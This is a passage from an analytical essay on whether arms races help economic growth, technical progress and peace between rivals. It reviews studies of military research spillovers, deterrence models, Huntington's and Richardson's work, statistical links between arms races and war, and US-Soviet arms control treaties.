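If Melman was right, the jobs an arms race creates displace better jobs later. Some evidence supports him. Barro and Redlick found that military spending reduces investment, as he would have predicted. Peace Science Digest, a publication that promotes alternatives to war, summarises a study of six American conflicts which found that consumption and investment fell during most of them. But the six include the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan as well as the Cold War, so the study is better evidence about wars than about peacetime rivalry.

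The evidence on costs is mixed. Ilzetzki found that the unit cost of American military aircraft fell by more than 30 percent in about five years during the Second World War, as factories standardised their designs and copied methods from car makers. His earlier work suggests that military orders raise productivity most in plants already operating near capacity. This counts against the idea that military production is always wasteful, but the wartime government needed enormous numbers of aircraft quickly, and a contractor building a few expensive bombers in peacetime is under much less pressure to improve.

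Melman also pointed to West Germany and Japan, which spent less on arms than the United States, grew faster, and took over markets that American firms had dominated. But both countries were rebuilding after the war and could adopt methods American firms had already developed. From the 1990s the United States grew faster than Germany or Japan, even though it still spent a larger share of its output on defence.

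Comparisons across countries don't clearly support Melman or his opponents. In the 1970s Emile Benoit found that developing countries with large defence budgets grew faster, which started a long dispute. Ilzetzki describes a 1995 review by Rati Ram that found little correlation either way. A 2012 meta-analysis of many studies found a positive relationship, but a 2019 update found none. In 2020 Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found no relationship between military spending and either growth or investment. The harm to civilian industry that Melman described may be real but small, or gains from military research may offset it in some countries. These results are hard to reconcile with either a large benefit to growth or a large harm.

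## Rivalry between states and technical progress

Military research could make up for some of the harm that Melman described, because civilian industries have found many uses for things that armies paid to develop. Some writers go further and argue that modern economies need military research to keep growing quickly. On this view, growth depends on a few very large inventions, such as the computer, which take decades of expensive work that may fail. Private firms won't pay for that work because the profits come late and go partly to other firms. Governments could pay, but voters will accept the cost only if they fear a rival. These writers conclude that without arms races, growth would slow, and people who had stopped getting richer would start fighting over what they had.

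In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman defended a version of the claim that stability depends on growth. He argued that people become more tolerant and more attached to democracy when living standards are rising. But slow growth doesn't always bring disorder. Japan has had three decades of slow growth and is still one of the most orderly countries in the world. So stability might not require rivalry between states, even if rapid growth did.

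### Ruttan's six technologies

*Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), by the economist Vernon Ruttan, makes the most detailed case for the importance of military research. It studies six "general-purpose technologies" (technologies that change many industries at once): mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and the space industries. Ruttan came to the subject reluctantly, after realising that his earlier book on the same technologies had overlooked the military's part in them.

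In Ruttan's account, the armed forces often mattered most as customers. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built the first working transistor in 1947. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was funding about half of Bell's transistor work, and as late as 1960 the military and related agencies bought almost 80 percent of all semiconductors, according to a lecture Ruttan gave on the book. Firms make a product more cheaply as they gain experience, so these orders brought prices down towards what civilians would pay. The armed forces also wanted a second supplier for each part, which spread manufacturing knowledge to more firms.

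In the late 1940s, Boeing doubted that it could sell enough jet airliners to cover the cost of developing one. It then won an Air Force contract for a jet tanker that could refuel bombers in flight, which solved the problem of funding what became its first jet airliner, the 707. The US Army also paid for ENIAC, the first all-purpose electronic computer, and a Defense Department agency built the network that grew into the internet.

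Ruttan concluded that each of the six technologies would have reached civilian users much later without military money, and that nuclear power might not have arrived at all. He wrote that the United States "may" need a major war, or the threat of one, to develop new technologies on this scale. He didn't want to believe that the country was incapable of designing civilian institutions for the purpose, but he wasn't optimistic that it would. He also doubted that military research would produce such technologies again, because the arms industry had shrunk to a few large firms and the armed forces had turned to short-term missions.

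This is much weaker than saying that growth requires an arms race, since a delay is not a permanent loss. If jet airliners had arrived ten years later, the economy would have grown more slowly for a while and then gained most of the same benefits. Ruttan also based his judgements about what would have happened without the military on historical narrative rather than statistics. *Review article*, in the Economics of Peace and Security Journal, criticises the research as too casual to support the conclusions.

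Ruttan's own history includes two large exceptions, electric power and biotechnology. Thomas Edison and his competitors developed electric power entirely with private money, and the electricity industry was the source of almost half of American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s. Ruttan expected biotechnology to provide the most important new technologies of the early twenty-first century. Private foundations and government agencies outside the Pentagon had paid for nearly all the early research in it. When the American and Soviet armed forces became interested in biological weapons, they had to get the expertise from university and health laboratories.

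It is also hard to decide which inventions count as military. In the 1960s a Pentagon study traced the research behind twenty weapons systems back about twenty years and concluded that military need had motivated most of it. Studies for the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, looked back much further and found that earlier science with no military purpose had mattered more. Both findings could be right if scientists discover something out of curiosity and an army later pays to turn it into a product.

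### Money, urgency and rivals

Ruttan chose technologies that succeeded, which makes military research look more productive than it is. Economists have since made more systematic comparisons, but their results can be hard to interpret. American radar researchers in 1942 had a large public budget, an urgent deadline and a dangerous enemy, and any of these might explain their rapid progress. The case for arms races requires that having an enemy contributed something that money and a deadline alone could not.

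The radar researchers worked for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the US government set up to pay universities and companies for war research. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the effects of OSRD's more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. They grouped American patents into clusters by county and type of technology, so electronics and chemicals patents from the same county were in separate clusters. For each cluster, they measured the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, then tracked the number of new patents until 1970.

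Before 1940, the clusters that later received heavy funding from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were growing no faster than the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than those that had received nothing. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, communications patents were more than ten times their pre-war number by 1965. The growth came largely from new firms and inventors who gathered around the wartime centres, and neither the original contractors nor later government funding explains it. Some of it may have come at the expense of other regions, since engineers who moved to these clusters stopped inventing where they had worked before.

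All these clusters were in the same war, so the enemy can't explain why some grew faster than others. Gross and Sampat also found that, in the fields OSRD funded most heavily, patenting after the war increased over 50 percent more in the United States than in Britain and France. Britain had fought the same enemy for longer, which suggests that money and organisation mattered more than the enemy did. However, Britain and France also came out of the war much poorer.

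Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied defence research mostly in peacetime, using data on industries in many rich countries and on firms in France. Governments may give research money to industries that are already doing well, so a simple comparison could overstate the money's effect. To avoid this, the economists predicted how much each industry would get from changes in the total defence research budget. When that budget grows, aerospace gets far more of the increase than food processing, whatever the prospects of either industry.

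In the 2019 version of the study, Moretti and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads firms to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. In an industry where the government spends $100 million on research and firms spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would bring another $10 to 12 million from the firms. Productivity also rose. Firms in the same industry abroad did more research too, so a country may gain from an arms race it isn't in. This weakens the claim that every country needs a rival, though someone could still argue that the world needs at least one pair of rivals.

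In "The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending" (2025), Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico came closest to separating the effects of research spending from those of war. Most studies of the fiscal multiplier follow the economy for only a few years after a change in spending, but they used about 125 years of American data to follow it for more than a decade. They found that military spending raises output for a long time because it shifts government budgets towards research. Public research unrelated to war also raised output, as one would expect if the gains came from research spending rather than from military rivalry.

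### The space race

The space race is a better test of peacetime rivalry than the Second World War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created the space agency NASA, whose budget rose from 0.9 percent of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4 percent in 1966. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2025) studies how this spending affected American manufacturing.

NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at the relevant technology and might have prospered anyway. To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a country needed to reach space, and searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies. They used the Soviet programme because NASA's own choices might reflect which American firms looked promising (Kantor and Whalley 2023, an earlier version of the paper).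 An industry in a county had "high space capability" if it was already working on the listed technologies, and they compared these industries with others from 1947 to 1992.

*Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025), an interview with both economists, reports that firms in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 percent relative to the rest. But they did not become much more productive, and neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties seemed to benefit. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University (2026) gives as typical of government spending. The multiplier was 1.6 in the 2023 version of the study, so the figure seems to depend heavily on the method. Both versions found little sign of productivity gains. The study covers only manufacturing in large urban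 counties and leaves out NASA's own research centres and its spending at universities, so it may miss some of the benefits.

OSRD and NASA both had large budgets, deadlines and a feared rival, yet only OSRD's work seems to have spread far beyond its contractors. Rivalry therefore can't explain the difference. Kantor suggests that the space programme mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development, whereas OSRD moved into fields that had barely begun, such as microwave radar. The outcomes measured also differ, since a county can produce many patents without its factories becoming more productive.

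| Study | What it compares | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat | Clusters with more or less OSRD money during the same war | The effect of research money spent in an emergency |
| Moretti and colleagues | Industries and firms that got more or less government research money | The effect of research money, mostly without an emergency |
| Antolin-Diaz and Surico | The American economy before and after changes in public spending | The effect of research money, with and without war |
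| Kantor and Whalley | Industries more or less suited to space work, before and after Sputnik | The effect of contracts for one urgent project |

None of these studies compares a country that has a rival with a similar country that has no rival but spends as much on research. Most use rivalry as the multiplier studies do, as an outside cause of changes in spending, so they measure the effect of the spending.

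### What military research costs

Secrecy can slow technical progress, a problem that civilian research mostly avoids. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,000 inventions secret. Daniel Gross found in "The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation" (2023) that the affected firms moved their patenting into other fields for at least fifteen years. Other inventors also built less on the hidden ideas, and fewer of those ideas became products. The government lifted nearly all of these orders when the war ended, but an arms race can keep inventions secret for decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of encryption that later protected payments on the internet. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. The public had the method before then only because three researchers at MIT invented it independently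 and published it in 1977.

Melman's complaint that weapons work takes engineers from civilian industry also has some support. It takes years to train a scientist, so when research budgets grow quickly, some of the money goes into higher salaries for existing scientists instead of more research. Austan Goolsbee estimated in 1998 that economists who ignore this may overstate the effect of government research spending by as much as 30 to 50 percent. Moretti and colleagues found that firms in industries that get defence money increase their own research, but comparing industries can't show how much other industries lose when their engineers leave.

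Military needs can also lead civilian industry to adopt the wrong design. In 1950 the US Navy chose a reactor cooled by ordinary water for its first nuclear submarine, and American power companies later adopted the same type. Ruttan thought that the industry had settled on it too early and was still stuck with it half a century later. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan in the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles, received several times the resources of the project that built the atomic bomb, but two decades later Ruttan could not identify any major civilian technology that had come from it.

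### Raising research money without a military rival

Rivalry clearly helps governments raise money for research, although the studies don't show that a rival makes research more productive. Congress roughly tripled the National Science Foundation's budget within two years of Sputnik. President Kennedy told the head of NASA in 1962 that he was not that interested in space, and that only the race with the Soviet Union justified spending so much on it. But this money can disappear quickly. NASA's share of federal spending fell by more than half between 1966 and 1970, and by 1975 it was no more than 1 percent.

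Governments have also paid for large research projects without a military rival. In 1990 the United States began the Human Genome Project, which aimed to read the full sequence of human DNA in fifteen years for about $3 billion. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China joined in, agreed to publish their data within a day, and finished in 2003, two years early. The project did involve competition. Some American supporters worried about Japanese biotechnology, and the public laboratories sped up after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first. Commercial rivalry hindered later work much as military secrecy does. Celera for a time charged others to use the genes it had sequenced first, and Heidi Williams found in 2013 that this reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent.

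The Human Genome Project was much smaller than the Moon programme. In 1966 alone, NASA spent almost twice what the whole project cost, even before adjusting for inflation. But medical research as a whole is on the same scale as the Moon programme. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, when the United States had no military rival of similar strength. By 2021 the agency was getting about $43 billion a year, compared with $51 billion for NASA's peak budget in 2021 dollars. Voters fear cancer as well as foreign armies, so public support for research can continue after a military rivalry ends.

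Covid-19 was an emergency without a military enemy. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December, although vaccines had usually taken years to develop. The US government committed more than $10 billion to vaccines in 2020, much of it in orders placed before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. As with the early transistors, a guaranteed buyer made it worth building factories early. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, argue that parts of OSRD's approach are still useful in crises, though they warn against generalising too far from the war.

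Military rivalry played some part in the vaccine effort. The Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna, another vaccine maker, up to $25 million in 2013, and army officers helped to run the American programme. Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite. But an American and a German company, Pfizer and BioNTech, developed their vaccine together, with early support from the German government. The threat of the disease was already a reason to develop vaccines, and it is hard to see what an arms race would have added.

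A better objection is that medical research is unusually popular, because everyone expects to be ill one day. Research with no obvious use may depend more on fear of a rival. The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, is probably the best example of a large research project that suffered from the end of an arms race. Congress cancelled it in 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, after spending about $2 billion on it. Its cost had more than doubled, but its supporters could also no longer argue that the United States had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in physics.

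But the following year a group of European governments approved a similar machine, the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. It cost several billion dollars, and in 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, one of the particles the Texas machine was meant to find. CERN's members had no military reason to build it. They shared the cost under a treaty that made it harder for any one parliament to cancel the project. Having a rival can therefore help persuade a legislature to fund research quickly, and some projects may fail without one, but other governments have found ways to pay for the same research.

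## Arms races and peace between rivals

An arms race that kept rivals from going to war might be worth its cost even if it did nothing for unity, employment or research. People who believe that arms races keep the peace often quote a Latin saying, "if you want peace, prepare for war". Others believe that arms races cause wars, and each side can point to a world war that seems to prove it right. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made the First World War inevitable, and that the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. The 1930s seemed to support the opposite view, because Britain, France and the United States armed too slowly to stop Germany, Italy and Japan.

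### The two parts of strategic stability

Specialists divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first, and arms race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons in peacetime. A rivalry can have one without the other. Suppose two countries keep all their bombers on open airfields. Each may be content with the number it has, but in a crisis both know that whoever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Now suppose they instead keep missiles on submarines that the other can't find. Neither gains much by attacking first, but they may go on building submarines because neither wants to have fewer. The countries with submarines are safer despite their arms race, because the submarines are hidden and not because they build more every year.

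An argument for deterrence supports having some level of arms, but not necessarily a race to build more. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had both worked at the Pentagon, estimated the damage that American one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union. If 400 reached their targets, they would kill about 30 percent of the population and destroy 76 percent of industry. If 800 did, they would kill 39 percent and destroy 77 percent. The threat of losing another 1 percent of industry is unlikely to deter a leader who is already willing to lose 76 percent.

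The United States needed more than 400 warheads because a Soviet attack would have destroyed some before they could be launched. That was a reason to protect the warheads or keep a fixed reserve. But a country has to keep building only if its rival keeps getting better at destroying its weapons or intercepting them.

### Build-ups that end in deterrence

Two countries may still need to build up their weapons before each can deter the other. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984), the economists Intriligator and Brito used a model of a missile war to show that an arms race could lead to peace or war, depending on the weapons each side has at the start and end. Disarming could also lead to either.

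A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that every two missiles fired at the enemy's missiles destroy one on average, and that a country will not attack if it expects at least 100 missiles in return.

| A's missiles | B's missiles | A's missiles left if B strikes first | B's missiles left if A strikes first | Who is deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 75 | 75 | Neither |
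| 400 | 250 | 275 | 50 | Only B |
| 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 | Both |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | Both |

If two countries both build up from 150 missiles to 250, they become safer, and they lose that safety if both cut back to 150. But the build-up is dangerous if one country gets far ahead of the other along the way. Once both have 250, more missiles would add no deterrence, so they could stop building.

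The best reason for going on to 1,000 missiles each is that large arsenals leave more room for error. When both countries have 250, A needs only slightly more than 300 to escape deterrence, but when both have 1,000, it needs more than 1,800. This is a good argument against cutting arsenals to the bare minimum, especially if one side might cheat, but it supports only a high level of arms, which the two countries could reach and then hold.

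The example also assumes that each missile destroys, on average, only half of an enemy missile. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union began putting several warheads on each missile, so that one missile could threaten several others in their silos. If each missile destroys 1.5 enemy missiles, two equal arsenals can never deter each other, however large they are, because whoever strikes first can destroy all of the other's missiles. In practice both countries also had submarines, which kept a surprise attack from succeeding. Intriligator and Brito found that competition in the quality of weapons can make a crisis less stable, and multiple warheads are an example.

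Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, warned against drawing policy conclusions from this sort of model because a small change in the assumptions can alter the result. The alternative models he considered mainly implied that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely.

### Huntington on races as a substitute for war

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Huntington (1958) used history rather than models. He listed thirteen arms races since 1840 and asked when a race leads to war and when it takes the place of war. The Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987 and added the outcome of each race except the US-Soviet one, which was still going on.

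| How the race ended | Races | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| War | France and Germany before 1914; Germany against France, Britain and the Soviet Union, and Japan against the United States, before the Second World War | 3 to 7 |
| Arms agreement | Argentina and Chile; Britain and the United States; Japan and the United States after 1916 | 6 to 14 |
| Petered out | France and Britain from 1840; France and Germany from 1874; Britain against France and Russia; Britain and Germany before 1914 | 14 to 26 |

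Huntington thought arms races were most dangerous near the start. When a challenger begins to build up its arms, its rival may attack before it loses its lead. Or the rival may do nothing for years and then rearm in a panic, as Huntington thought Britain and France had done in the 1930s. This tempts the challenger to fight while it is still ahead. If the two countries get through this period, their yearly increases become regular and expected, and they are more likely to settle their quarrel or let the race lapse.

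The lengths of the races in the table fit this theory, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A war ends the arms race, so races that lead to war would tend to be short even if the risk of war were the same every year. The British-German naval race "petered out" in 1912, and the two countries were at war two years later. Also, four of the five races that ended in war led to the same war.

Huntington also distinguished between quantitative races, in which countries build more of the same weapons, and qualitative races, in which they replace old weapons with better ones. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon, which the country with more money and determination usually wins, and a qualitative race to a series of sprints. Each new weapon erases earlier leads, so the rivals stay roughly equal and neither can expect an easy victory. For example, Britain had 63 older battleships to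 Germany's 26, but these mattered little after Britain introduced the much more powerful *Dreadnought*. By 1908, Britain had authorised twelve ships of the new type and Germany nine.

Huntington thought that quantitative races also put more strain on a country at home. They take a growing share of its money and men, so the government has to stir up fear and hostility to justify the sacrifice, and people may eventually prefer war to continuing the race. He therefore saw a common enemy as a danger, whereas other writers value it as a source of unity. A qualitative race need not cost more each year, because new weapons replace old ones. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million to £32.2 million between 1903 and 1908, even though Britain built the *Dreadnought* in that period.

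He concluded that a qualitative arms race might replace war by letting great powers compete without fighting. Until world politics changed fundamentally, he argued, such a race "may well be a most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

The historical record gives Huntington some support. According to the Federation's classification, four of the six finished races that were purely quantitative ended in war, compared with one of the six in which new weapons mattered. But three of those four wars were part of the Second World War. The US-Soviet race also became more quantitative than Huntington had expected. The American stockpile more than quadrupled between 1958 and 1967, and the Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 1,000 warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. The race ended in agreements, an outcome he had considered possible for a quantitative race.

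Huntington compared the qualitative race mainly with limited wars and quantitative races. A qualitative race may well be better than either, but that doesn't make it better than two fixed arsenals that neither side can destroy. He doubted that countries could agree to stop inventing weapons, and he feared that a ban on new missiles would only lead them to build more bombers. These are serious practical objections to some treaties, but they don't show that rivals need new weapons to stay at peace.

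### The long peace

In "The Long Peace" (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis tried to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union had been rivals for forty years without fighting each other. He partly credited nuclear weapons, because they made leaders cautious in crises that might have led earlier governments to war. He also argued that a world divided into two blocs was relatively simple to manage, and that the two countries had few direct quarrels over land or trade. He pointed to spy satellites, which let each country see what the other was building, and to unwritten rules that both followed, such as not using force in the other's sphere of influence.

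Only one of these explanations depends on nuclear weapons, and it depends on the weapons existing rather than growing in number. The satellites probably kept the peace partly by slowing the arms race, since governments that can count their rival's missiles are less likely to build extra ones out of fear. Gaddis's argument therefore supports deterrence much more than arms races.

Forty years without a war is also weak evidence that the risk of war was low. With a 2 percent risk every year, the chance of avoiding war for all forty years would have been 45 percent. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that the risk was continuously high, and that the superpowers managed it, sometimes barely, through direct communication, a shared understanding of each other's nuclear red lines, and having hours to make decisions.

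The arms race caused some of the danger. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the crisis that followed is the closest the two countries are known to have come to nuclear war. The peace was also limited to the superpowers. Millions of people died in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where at least one superpower was fighting or arming a side.

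### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and on whether other countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

A country that builds fortresses along its border can protect itself without alarming anyone, because fortresses can't be used to invade. The security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and the same weapons are used for both. Even a government that wants peace must then be ready to strike first, and its neighbours can't tell it apart from an aggressor. Many European generals believed in 1914 that the side that attacked first would win, so when one country mobilised, the others hurried to do the same.

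The balance between attack and defence also affects how many weapons deterrence requires. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that countries are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because countries then have to keep large forces to deter each other, and the wars that do occur are long and destructive. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are more likely but tend to be quicker and smaller. If this is right, a large military budget may reflect unlucky circumstances that a country would be glad to escape.

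People who disagree about arms races often disagree about what the rival wants. If the rival wants to conquer its neighbours, weapons may stop it and restraint may encourage it. If it is mainly afraid, more weapons will make it more afraid. Nazi Germany wanted conquest, so the lesson of the 1930s, that restraint can encourage an aggressor, was right for that case. But a government usually has to decide whether to arm without being sure which kind of rival it faces.

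In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser proposed judging a build-up by whether it is the best way for a country to protect itself. If the country's situation requires one, arming is the right policy even if it might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. A build-up that doesn't suit the situation makes the country less safe. By this standard, Britain was right to rearm in the 1930s and should have started sooner.

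Germany's naval build-up before 1914 made it less safe. Admiral Tirpitz thought Germany didn't need to match the British navy, only to have enough ships to damage it so badly in a fight that Britain would then be at the mercy of France and Russia. As Huntington describes, Britain responded by improving relations with both, so Germany spent heavily on a fleet weaker than Britain's and ended up with more enemies.

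Even when Glaser's test favours arming, it shows only that one country should arm in response to its circumstances. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each rival may need to arm while the other does, although both would be safer if neither did. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) similarly finds, using a model in which countries take turns making decisions, that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for peace or for war. In the model, two countries that want peace will keep it if each knows what the other wants, but they may not keep it without that knowledge.

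One result of the same model supports the case for arms races. If only one country stops preparing for war, this can sometimes cause violence, even if stopping gives that country a military advantage. This is a good reason for rivals to stop together and let each other verify it.

### Richardson's equations

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, worked out how two frightened countries might respond to each other. Let x be the amount of arms that country A has and y the amount that country B has. Richardson's model consists of two equations:

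dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are the speeds at which each country's arms are increasing. In the first equation, each term on the right pushes A's arms up or down:

- **ky is A's fear of B.** The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A reacts.
- **−ax is the burden of A's own arms.** The more A already has, the more they cost to keep, and a measures how much this slows it down.
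- **g is A's grievance against B.** A positive g makes A build even if B has no arms at all.

The second equation describes B in the same way, with l for its fear, b for its burden and h for its grievance.

Suppose that a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, and that both countries react mildly, with k = l = 1. Their arms stop changing when y − 2x + 10 = 0 and x − 2y + 10 = 0, and the only solution is x = y = 10. If both start below this level, they build up to it, and if both start above it, they come down to it.

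Now suppose both countries are more fearful, with k = l = 3, and everything else is the same. If each has x arms, each country's arms grow at a rate of 3x − 2x + 10, or x + 10. This rate is always positive and rises with x, so the build-up has no limit. The table shows what happens if both start with no arms.

| Years | Arms of each country, k = l = 1 | Arms of each country, k = l = 3 |
|---|---|---|
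| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

In general, arms settle at a fixed level if ab is greater than kl, meaning the burden of arms outweighs fear. Here ab is 4, and kl is 1 in the mild case and 9 in the fearful case.

Mathematicians call the mild case stable, meaning only that arms are bounded, not that the countries are at peace. The equations don't represent war or the decision to start one. If g and h were 100 instead of 10, both countries would settle at 100, with ten times the grievances and ten times the weapons, and the result would be just as stable. The equations also don't distinguish bombers on open airfields from missiles on submarines. Richardson's stability is therefore close to arms race stability but has nothing to do with crisis stability.

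In the fearful case, replacing the grievances with goodwill makes the outcome depend on how heavily armed the countries are at the start. If g = h = −10, the speed for two equally armed countries becomes x − 10. Two countries that start with 12 each will race without limit, but if they start with 8 each, they will disarm completely, because every cut makes the other side less afraid.

Richardson found that spending by the two European alliances before 1914 fitted a formula for unlimited growth very closely. But he had only five years of figures, from 1909 to 1913, and many other formulas would fit so few points. A deeper problem is that, as Fearon points out, countries in models like Richardson's don't make choices. In a paper on arming, he could find no model in which countries decide how much to build in each period, keep the weapons they have built, and can attack whenever they want. The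 repeated prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet these conditions either. It is therefore hard to learn from either model whether an arms race makes war more likely.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tried to answer the question by counting how often arms races are followed by war. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 military confrontations between major powers. Of those that followed an arms race, 82 percent became wars, compared with only 4 percent of the rest. His finding started a long debate. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, classified Wallace's cases differently and found no clear link between arms races and war. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. Miller (2025) gives the case counts from these studies and adds a test of his own. The last column shows how many wars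 would have followed arms races if the races had made no difference to the outcome.

| Study | Confrontations after a race that became wars | Other confrontations that became wars | Wars expected after a race if races made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 7 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 2 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 6 |
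| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 8 |

Wallace's result was so strong mainly because he counted each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate case, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the war had begun. If Germany's rearmament in the 1930s led to one great war, counting that war several times makes the link between arms races and war look much stronger than it is.

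Wallace's measure of an arms race was also doubtful. He multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth and treated a high product as a sign of a race. If both grow by 10 percent, the product is 100, but it is also 100 if one grows by 50 percent and the other by 2 percent, which is hardly a race. Miller adds that Wallace never published the measure itself, so other researchers couldn't reproduce it.

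Diehl's result has the opposite weakness, because it rests on only thirteen races. One more war among them would have raised the rate from 23 to 31 percent. Sample found a link with every measure and list of disputes she used, and leaving out the most controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years.

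Sample (2002) pointed out in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* that nearly all the early studies covered only major powers. Miller's test includes smaller rivals, and he counts a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died. He warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished, but his result is close to Sample's, and the difference between his two groups is much too large to be due to chance.

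All four counts include only rivals that had a confrontation, so they miss any confrontations that arms races prevented. For example, of 100 pairs of rivals without arms races, 60 might get into a confrontation and 6 might go to war. If arms races frightened most of another 100 pairs into caution, only 10 might get into a confrontation and 3 might go to war. A researcher who looked only at confrontations would find that 30 percent became wars after a race and 10 percent without one, and might conclude that races are dangerous, even though they had halved the number of wars.

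Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among rival countries between 1816 and 1993 whether or not a confrontation followed. The racing pairs had more confrontations and more wars than other rivals, although they should have had fewer confrontations if races deterred attacks. This is probably the most important result for the claim that races keep the peace, because it tests the claim directly and goes against it.

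The link between arms races and war does not prove that the races caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility between two countries led to both the arms and the war. Gibler and colleagues compared rivals only with other rivals and used a statistical model to allow for hostility. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and a government that expects a war will buy weapons first.

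Researchers can count a government's weapons more easily than they can find out why it bought them. Nioutsikos blames this difficulty for a stalemate in this kind of research, especially on Greece and Turkey. Defenders of arms races can use the uncertainty about motives to argue that perhaps countries race only when they are already close to war, and would have fought even more often if they hadn't armed. The statistics can't rule this out, but they provide no evidence for it.

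The evidence doesn't support the claim that arms races make war inevitable or the claim that they prevent it. In Sample's and Miller's counts, about three-quarters of the confrontations that followed an arms race did not become wars. But even Diehl, who found no clear link between arms races and war, found no sign that they prevent it.

### Ending a race without a war

Argentina and Chile stayed at peace after ending their arms race in 1902, which suggests that peace between rivals does not depend on such a race. They had competed for about twelve years over a disputed border and influence in South America, and Huntington describes how both neglected public works to pay for guns and ships from Europe. The president of Chile told an American diplomat that his country had to either use its weapons or reduce them. The two governments agreed to limit their navies and let an arbitrator settle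 the border. They have come close to war since, most seriously in 1978, but have never fought one.

Huntington thought that such agreements work best when they cover only a few kinds of weapons and settle the political quarrel at the same time. Arms control has aims besides ending a race. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, lists three: making war less likely, less destructive, and cheaper to prepare for. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed a series of treaties with these aims.

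| Treaty | In force | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on each side, under the treaty's counting rules |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads on each side |
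| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, under the treaty's counting rules |

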